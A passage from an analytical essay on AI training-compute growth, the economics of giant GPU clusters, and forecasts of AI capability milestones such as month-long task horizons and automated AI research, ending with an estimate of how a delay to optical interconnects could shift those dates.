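More specific estimates are guesses. The forecast suggests that Anthropic trained Mythos 5 with about 1.3e27 FLOP, which would suit a model with 1.3 trillion active and 10 trillion total parameters. At four bits each, 10 trillion parameters take up 5 TB and would fit in a single GB200 rack. We cannot confirm the total from prices, because the cost of processing input depends mainly on the active parameters. If the guess is even roughly right, rack memory did not limit the size of the largest models of 2026.

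### The case for mid-sized models

Lockwood argues that developers have little reason to train models of this size. He has since moved from Microsoft to VAST, which sells data-storage systems for AI. He presented the argument in a short talk at a 2026 supercomputing conference and describes it as part fact, part extrapolation and part editorializing.

Lockwood's main evidence is what happened after GPT-4. Microsoft built a much larger cluster for GPT-4's successor, and OpenAI used the cluster's full capacity to train the "massive" model of February 2025. Lockwood, who spent that year supporting the training of a massive model at Microsoft, says the result was not very good. OpenAI's first reasoning model, released a few months earlier, was received much better.

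He infers that OpenAI trained the reasoning model on a smaller, older cluster. His reasons are that the two models came out too close together to have shared a cluster, Microsoft had mentioned no second giant cluster, and OpenAI never described the reasoning model as hard to train. Even if he is right, reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model. The success of reasoning models shows that pretraining is not the only way to improve a model, but a better pretrained model could still help.

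Lockwood also describes how hard giant runs are to operate. Developers have used the first GPUs off the production line, along with new processors, network cards and protocols. Rare faults appear for the first time during the run, so specialists have to watch it day and night. A run can become unstable after weeks of apparently normal progress and produce a useless model.

Shorter runs reduce these risks. Lockwood calculates that a run that takes a month on 10,000 GPUs takes three days on 100,000 and uses about the same total GPU time. His data on production runs suggest that developers now prefer such short runs, but the data may come from VAST's customers rather than from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

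Giant clusters may no longer be necessary, and Lockwood attributes their continued construction mostly to sunk costs. Microsoft bought the land for its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in 2023, soon after GPT-4 appeared, and needed about three years to finish the site. Amazon's Rainier cluster, with nearly half a million Trainium2 chips for training Anthropic's models, came online in the same period. Lockwood thinks such clusters are still useful for training models quickly but doubts that developers will be able to justify an even larger generation.

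Sunk costs are a weaker explanation for newer commitments. In 2026, OpenAI planned to add several more gigawatts, although much of that capacity will serve users or run experiments. Anthropic priced Mythos 5 at twice the price of Opus 4.6, which suggests some customers will pay for a model that costs more to run. The GPT-4.5 episode is good evidence that a larger model can be a poor investment at a particular time, but it is only one case.

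Lockwood concludes that networks do not need to grow as quickly in the near future, which makes CPO less urgent. His argument supports this for scale-up links, since mid-sized models fit easily in today's copper racks. It is less convincing for the scale-out network, because his calculation that training time could fall from a month to three days assumes that training speeds up in proportion to the number of GPUs. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, spreading the batch over more GPUs reduced the time spent on arithmetic but not the time spent exchanging gradients. Developers who want to finish mid-sized models in days therefore need either much larger batches or a faster network between racks.

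## From training compute to dates for AI capabilities

To turn the size of the largest training run into a date, a forecaster has to estimate how much compute a given capability needs. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra based her estimate on the human brain and counted better algorithms as extra compute. Forecasters use the term "effective compute" for training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Her median date for AI with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution was 2050, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecast from the AI Futures Project. Several newer forecasts rely on trends in what AI systems can already do.

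### Task length as a measure of capability

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by the length of the software tasks an AI can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits an S-shaped curve that relates this time to the AI's chance of success. The AI's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

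A model's task length is much shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a task length of about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

METR (2026) found that the length of the longest tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, which is about 3.6-fold growth a year.

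Many forecasts use a task length of one working month as a milestone. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* compares such a task to a new employee's first project. But the tasks in METR's tests are self-contained, and METR (2026) points out that most months-long projects require collaboration. An AI that reaches the milestone may still be unable to replace an employee for a month.

### How compute growth determines the growth of task length

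Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a simple rule that links compute to task length. They start with

task length = F(A × C)

where C is training compute and A is the multiplier from better algorithms. F can be any smooth function. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find:

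growth rate of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

Here E is the compute spent on experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If experiment compute grows steadily, A also settles into steady growth. The right-hand side then has to stay constant, so A^β must grow as fast as E^λ:

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

These growth rates are logarithmic, so a quantity that grows fourfold a year has twice the growth rate of one that doubles. If γ is the percentage by which task length rises when training compute rises by 1%, then

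growth rate of task length = γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A)

Whitfill and colleagues assume that training compute and experiment compute grow at the same rate as their total, which they call R&D compute. The last two equations then combine into

growth rate of task length = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of R&D compute

Task length and R&D compute both grew at roughly constant rates through 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of task length, and a seven-month doubling time would become fourteen months.

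Their estimates are 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ ÷ β, so task length grows at 0.885 times the rate of R&D compute. For task length to double every seven months, compute would therefore have to grow 3.8-fold a year. This is within the historical range of three- to fourfold a year, a figure that *METR Time Horizons* attributes to the same paper.

The rule leaves out human researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues added them, halving compute growth reduced the growth of task length by about 45% instead of 50%. More importantly, the rule assumes that experiments are the main constraint on better algorithms. This excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems doing research improve software at an accelerating pace without needing more chips.

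### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, a plot of task length against training compute should rise in a straight line on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. Models within each family share nearly the same algorithms but differ in training compute. The researchers ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other task lengths from benchmark scores.

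A single slope fitted to 30 data points, covering about four orders of magnitude of compute, explained 90.6% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark. The trend flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained small and large Llama models on the same amount of text. Replacing each model's compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss raised the share explained to 94.9%.

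A curve with a falling slope fitted even better, at 97.2%, so γ may decline as models grow. Two model families are too few to settle this, and Whitfill and colleagues do not call the evidence decisive. The largest model in the test, Llama 3.1 405B, used about 1/3,000 of the compute in the middle case for 2030.

The same method implies that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9-fold to 37-fold. The share of progress that comes from software is therefore very uncertain.

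### OpenAI's spending and the seven-year delay

Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's R&D compute from 2018 to 2025 using its nonprofit tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They converted dollars to FLOP by reversing the method of Cottier and colleagues, which required guesses about GPUs, prices and utilization. The series includes training and experiments but not compute used to serve customers.

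The compute projection uses OpenAI's spending forecasts for 2026–2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. It assumes that spending will keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate after that, and that FLOP per dollar will improve as it has since 2018. Projected compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

On this path, AI can do one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. It reaches 80% reliability on them seven years later than on the plain trend. That delay is longer because the 80% task length is further from one month when the slowdown begins, so more of its growth happens at the slower rate. AI reaches 50% reliability on one-week tasks only two years late, but the delay is seven years with the falling slope that fitted the Llama and Qwen data slightly better.

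The forecast date depends as much on the starting point as on the growth rate. One working month is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings from Opus 4.6's 12 hours. At seven months per doubling, the 50% milestone would arrive in spring 2028, around the time the projected slowdown begins, so most of the four-year delay would disappear. This relies on a single model's estimate, which has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 61 hours.

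### Faster growth since 2024

*METR Time Horizons* estimates that task length has recently grown tenfold a year, doubling about every 3.5 months, without compute growth speeding up to match. OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold in 2025. If its R&D compute grew equally fast, Whitfill and colleagues' rule implies that task length should have grown only 3.8-fold.

One explanation for the faster growth is that developers quickly expanded reinforcement learning while it still used only a small share of training compute. They can't repeat that once it uses a large share, so *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. Even if task lengths then went back to doubling every seven months, two years of 3.5-month doublings would have made them about ten times as long as under the old trend, equal to an extra two years of progress at the old rate.

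The rule may therefore hold over long periods and still fail to predict a gain of this size when developers find a new way to use compute. Another such gain is possible after 2028, and it could offset several years of slower compute growth.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Project's model includes the feedback that Whitfill and colleagues leave out. As AI systems do more of the coding, developers can run experiments faster and improve algorithms sooner. The model's main milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI so useful that the leading developer would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

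In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time of task length from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the task length he thought an AC would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, a judgment based on Opus 4.6.

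Later in 2026, AI Futures Project added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Its simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

time to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 now and 20 for an AC, with a doubling time of five months. From these, the formula gives 21 months, or spring 2028 counting from mid-2026. The current uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees estimated theirs at 4 in April 2026, while a METR study found 1.04–1.2. METR considers its result too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 would add nearly two years.

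The AI Futures Project also estimates the date from AI company revenue. All three methods give similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the forecasters chose many of the inputs by judgment, and they acknowledge they may have favored values that supported their existing views.

The forecasting model also now simulates the leading developer's training run, because better algorithms help only once the developer has trained an AI system with them. This change makes training compute more important in the forecast and very fast progress after the AC milestone less likely.

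The strength of the feedback remains uncertain. In the December 2025 version, once AI had taken over research, better research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) was enough to make successive gains arrive faster in 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the last.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) tests whether the conclusion needs so much detail. It replaces the AI Futures Project's 33 parameters with eight and does not use task length. The share of AI research that AI can automate depends on effective compute:

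automated share = σ(v × (ln(effective compute) − ln(compute that automates half)))

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and v sets how quickly extra effective compute leads to more automation. People do the remaining work, so automating half of it doubles the speed of human research labor. In the median simulation, AI automates 99% of AI research during 2032. The date depends most on v and on how quickly software improvements become harder to find.

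### The case for multi-decade timelines

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, expects AI to take about 20 years to automate all remote work. He estimates that remote workers worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that amount in seven or eight years. Erdil expects this growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000. He gives full automation within ten years a 30% chance.

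He also doubts that AI research can speed itself up much without more chips, because researchers need real-world data and compute for experiments. He gives a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress will accelerate tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubles.

Erdil's second method compares AI hardware with human brains. At 1e15 FLOP/s per brain, the world's population has about 1e25 FLOP/s. Nvidia's data-center chips had about 4e21 FLOP/s at the end of 2024, so their total would need to grow 2,500-fold to match. That would happen in 2033 at 2.5-fold growth a year, or around 2039 if growth fell to 1.5-fold a year after 2028. Erdil's 20-year projection assumes a total of 1e26 FLOP/s, which implies average growth of 1.7-fold a year.

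Some of Erdil's evidence has weakened since April 2025. He observed that Nvidia had been adding about $20 billion of annualized revenue every quarter since early 2023. At that pace, annualized revenue would have grown by roughly $300 billion by late 2026. But Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October, or $463 billion annualized. Revenue growth has so far remained faster than linear, although this doesn't show how long exponential growth can last.

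### What the forecasts assume about compute after 2028

All of these forecasts include slower compute growth at some point. They differ mainly on whether AI will become good enough at research before the slowdown matters.

| Forecast | Compute after 2028 | Can AI research speed itself up? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | Follows OpenAI's 2025 forecasts to 2030, then keeps the 2029–2030 growth rate for spending | No | One-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 |
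| AI Futures Project, early 2026 | Growth falls gradually, to roughly 2-fold a year by 2030 and 1.25-fold by 2058 | Yes | AC in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| METR's simpler model | 2.6-fold growth a year until 2029, then as above | Yes, but people always do some of the work | 99% of AI research automated in 2032 |
| Erdil | Average growth of 1.7-fold a year from 2024 to the mid-2040s | Unlikely without more compute | All remote work automated around 2045 |

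The AI Futures growth rates are METR's approximation. The milestones also differ in difficulty, so the table does not show how much the forecasters would disagree about any single milestone.

Slower compute growth stretches out the later part of each forecast. Commenting on its December 2025 model, the AI Futures Project said that it projects slower growth in compute and human labor in later years. An AI that just misses a milestone in 2030 may therefore take many more years to reach it. *Slowdown After 2028* adds that natural text may run out at about the same time as compute growth slows, and that reinforcement learning may mostly bring out abilities the pretrained model already has. If both are true, developers will have few easy substitutes for compute.

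*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, treats compute growth as a result of AI progress. In the model, automation raises output, which pays for more chips and research, although costs rise when production expands quickly. According to the AI Futures Project, AGI arrives in 2034 under GATE's median settings. But GATE also implies that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI today, a result Epoch AI calls dubious.

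### Which compute matters

In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, growth in task length depends almost as much on experiment compute as on training compute. A 1% increase in training compute raises task length by 0.45%, and a 1% increase in experiment compute raises it by 0.43% once the resulting algorithms are in use. Scale-up optics help the largest training runs most, but many experiments are probably small enough to run well on existing racks.

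In one of their checks, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training uses a tenth of R&D compute. If so, a developer could soften a slowdown by moving chips from experiments to training. By their equations, the best split would be about half and half, which would multiply task length by 1.6. If task length doubles every seven months, that is a one-time gain of about five months.

Dean expects a leading developer in 2027 to use about 35% of its compute for experiments, 20% for generating synthetic training data and 5–10% for running AI researchers. Training runs and outside customers would each get about a fifth. Most of the work other than training runs can use separate racks or sites, and so can much of reinforcement learning.

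Erdil's forecast depends mainly on the total compute available for running AI systems. CPO in the scale-out network would let a power-limited site run only 2–4% more accelerators, so it would hardly change his dates. A shortage of HBM or N3 wafers could reduce training, experiments and deployment together.

### A two-year delay to scale-up optics

On the central estimate, the first frontier models trained with CPO or NPO scale-up links appear by early 2031. If the links arrive two years late, these models appear in early 2033. If the milestone is one-month tasks at 80% reliability, task length has to double 7.2 times from Opus 4.6's 70 minutes.

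In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, losing a gain in the speed of all R&D compute delays a milestone by

delay = doubling time of task length × 0.885 × log₂(gain)

The table uses gains of 1.1 and 1.4, the ends of the most defensible range for larger and faster scale-up domains. The delay matters only if the milestone would otherwise fall between early 2031 and early 2033.

| Assumption about progress | Doubling time | Milestone without optics | Shift with a 1.1× gain | Shift with a 1.4× gain |
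|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast: recent pace continues | 4 months | Mid-2028 | None | None |
| Long-run trend continues | 7 months | Spring 2030 | None | None |
| Slow: growth rate of compute halves after 2028 | 14 months from 2029 | Mid-2031 | 1.7 months | 6 months |
| Very slow: compute grows 1.5-fold a year after 2028 | 23 months from 2029 | Spring 2033 | Up to 3 months | Up to 10 months |

In the fast case, the AI reaches the milestone before optical links could help, even if they arrive on the earliest schedule. On the long-run trend, the first models trained with optical links would appear in early 2030 on that same schedule, shortly before the milestone. A two-year delay in those models would delay the milestone by 0.9 to 3 months.

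The shifts are larger in the slow cases because each increase in compute takes longer to replace. They are probably too large, since they assume that every experiment gets the same speedup as the largest training run. If only training gets the speedup, the shifts fall by about half. In the slow case, the two-year delay would then move the milestone by one to three months.

Faster software progress has the opposite effect. METR's simpler model starts with software improving fivefold a year. Together with twofold compute growth, that makes effective compute grow tenfold a year. A 1.1-fold hardware gain is then worth about two weeks and a 1.4-fold gain less than two months, if we ignore the extra experiments the gain would allow.

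### The shift compared with the forecast's uncertainty

Measurement error alone can move the milestone by more than the optics delay does. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's task length at 80% reliability runs from 27 to 170 minutes. That range covers 2.7 doublings, or 11 months at the recent pace and 19 months on the long-run trend. Averaging over several models would reduce this error, but METR's tests are also running out of tasks hard enough for the best models, so the results depend more on the method of analysis. When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March, the 50% task lengths of recent models fell by up to 20%. At a seven-month doubling time, a 20% reduction equals 2.3 months of growth, about the same as the effect of the optics delay in the slow case.

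The choice of tasks can make a far larger difference. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will complete half of the software tasks that would take people years or decades, provided the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. The author also raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

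Assumptions about future growth matter most, moving the milestone in the table above from mid-2028 to spring 2033. The AI Futures Project's original model has a parameter for whether successive doublings of task length get easier. METR calculates that changing this parameter could move the AC date from 2028 to 2049. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an AC by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085.

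The possible shift must also be weighted by the chance that the milestone falls in the affected years. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of an AC at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. If the 20% between those dates is spread evenly, the chance of an AC in the two years from early 2031 is about 8%. Multiplying that by the slow case's shift of 1.7 to 6 months gives an average delay of four days to two weeks.
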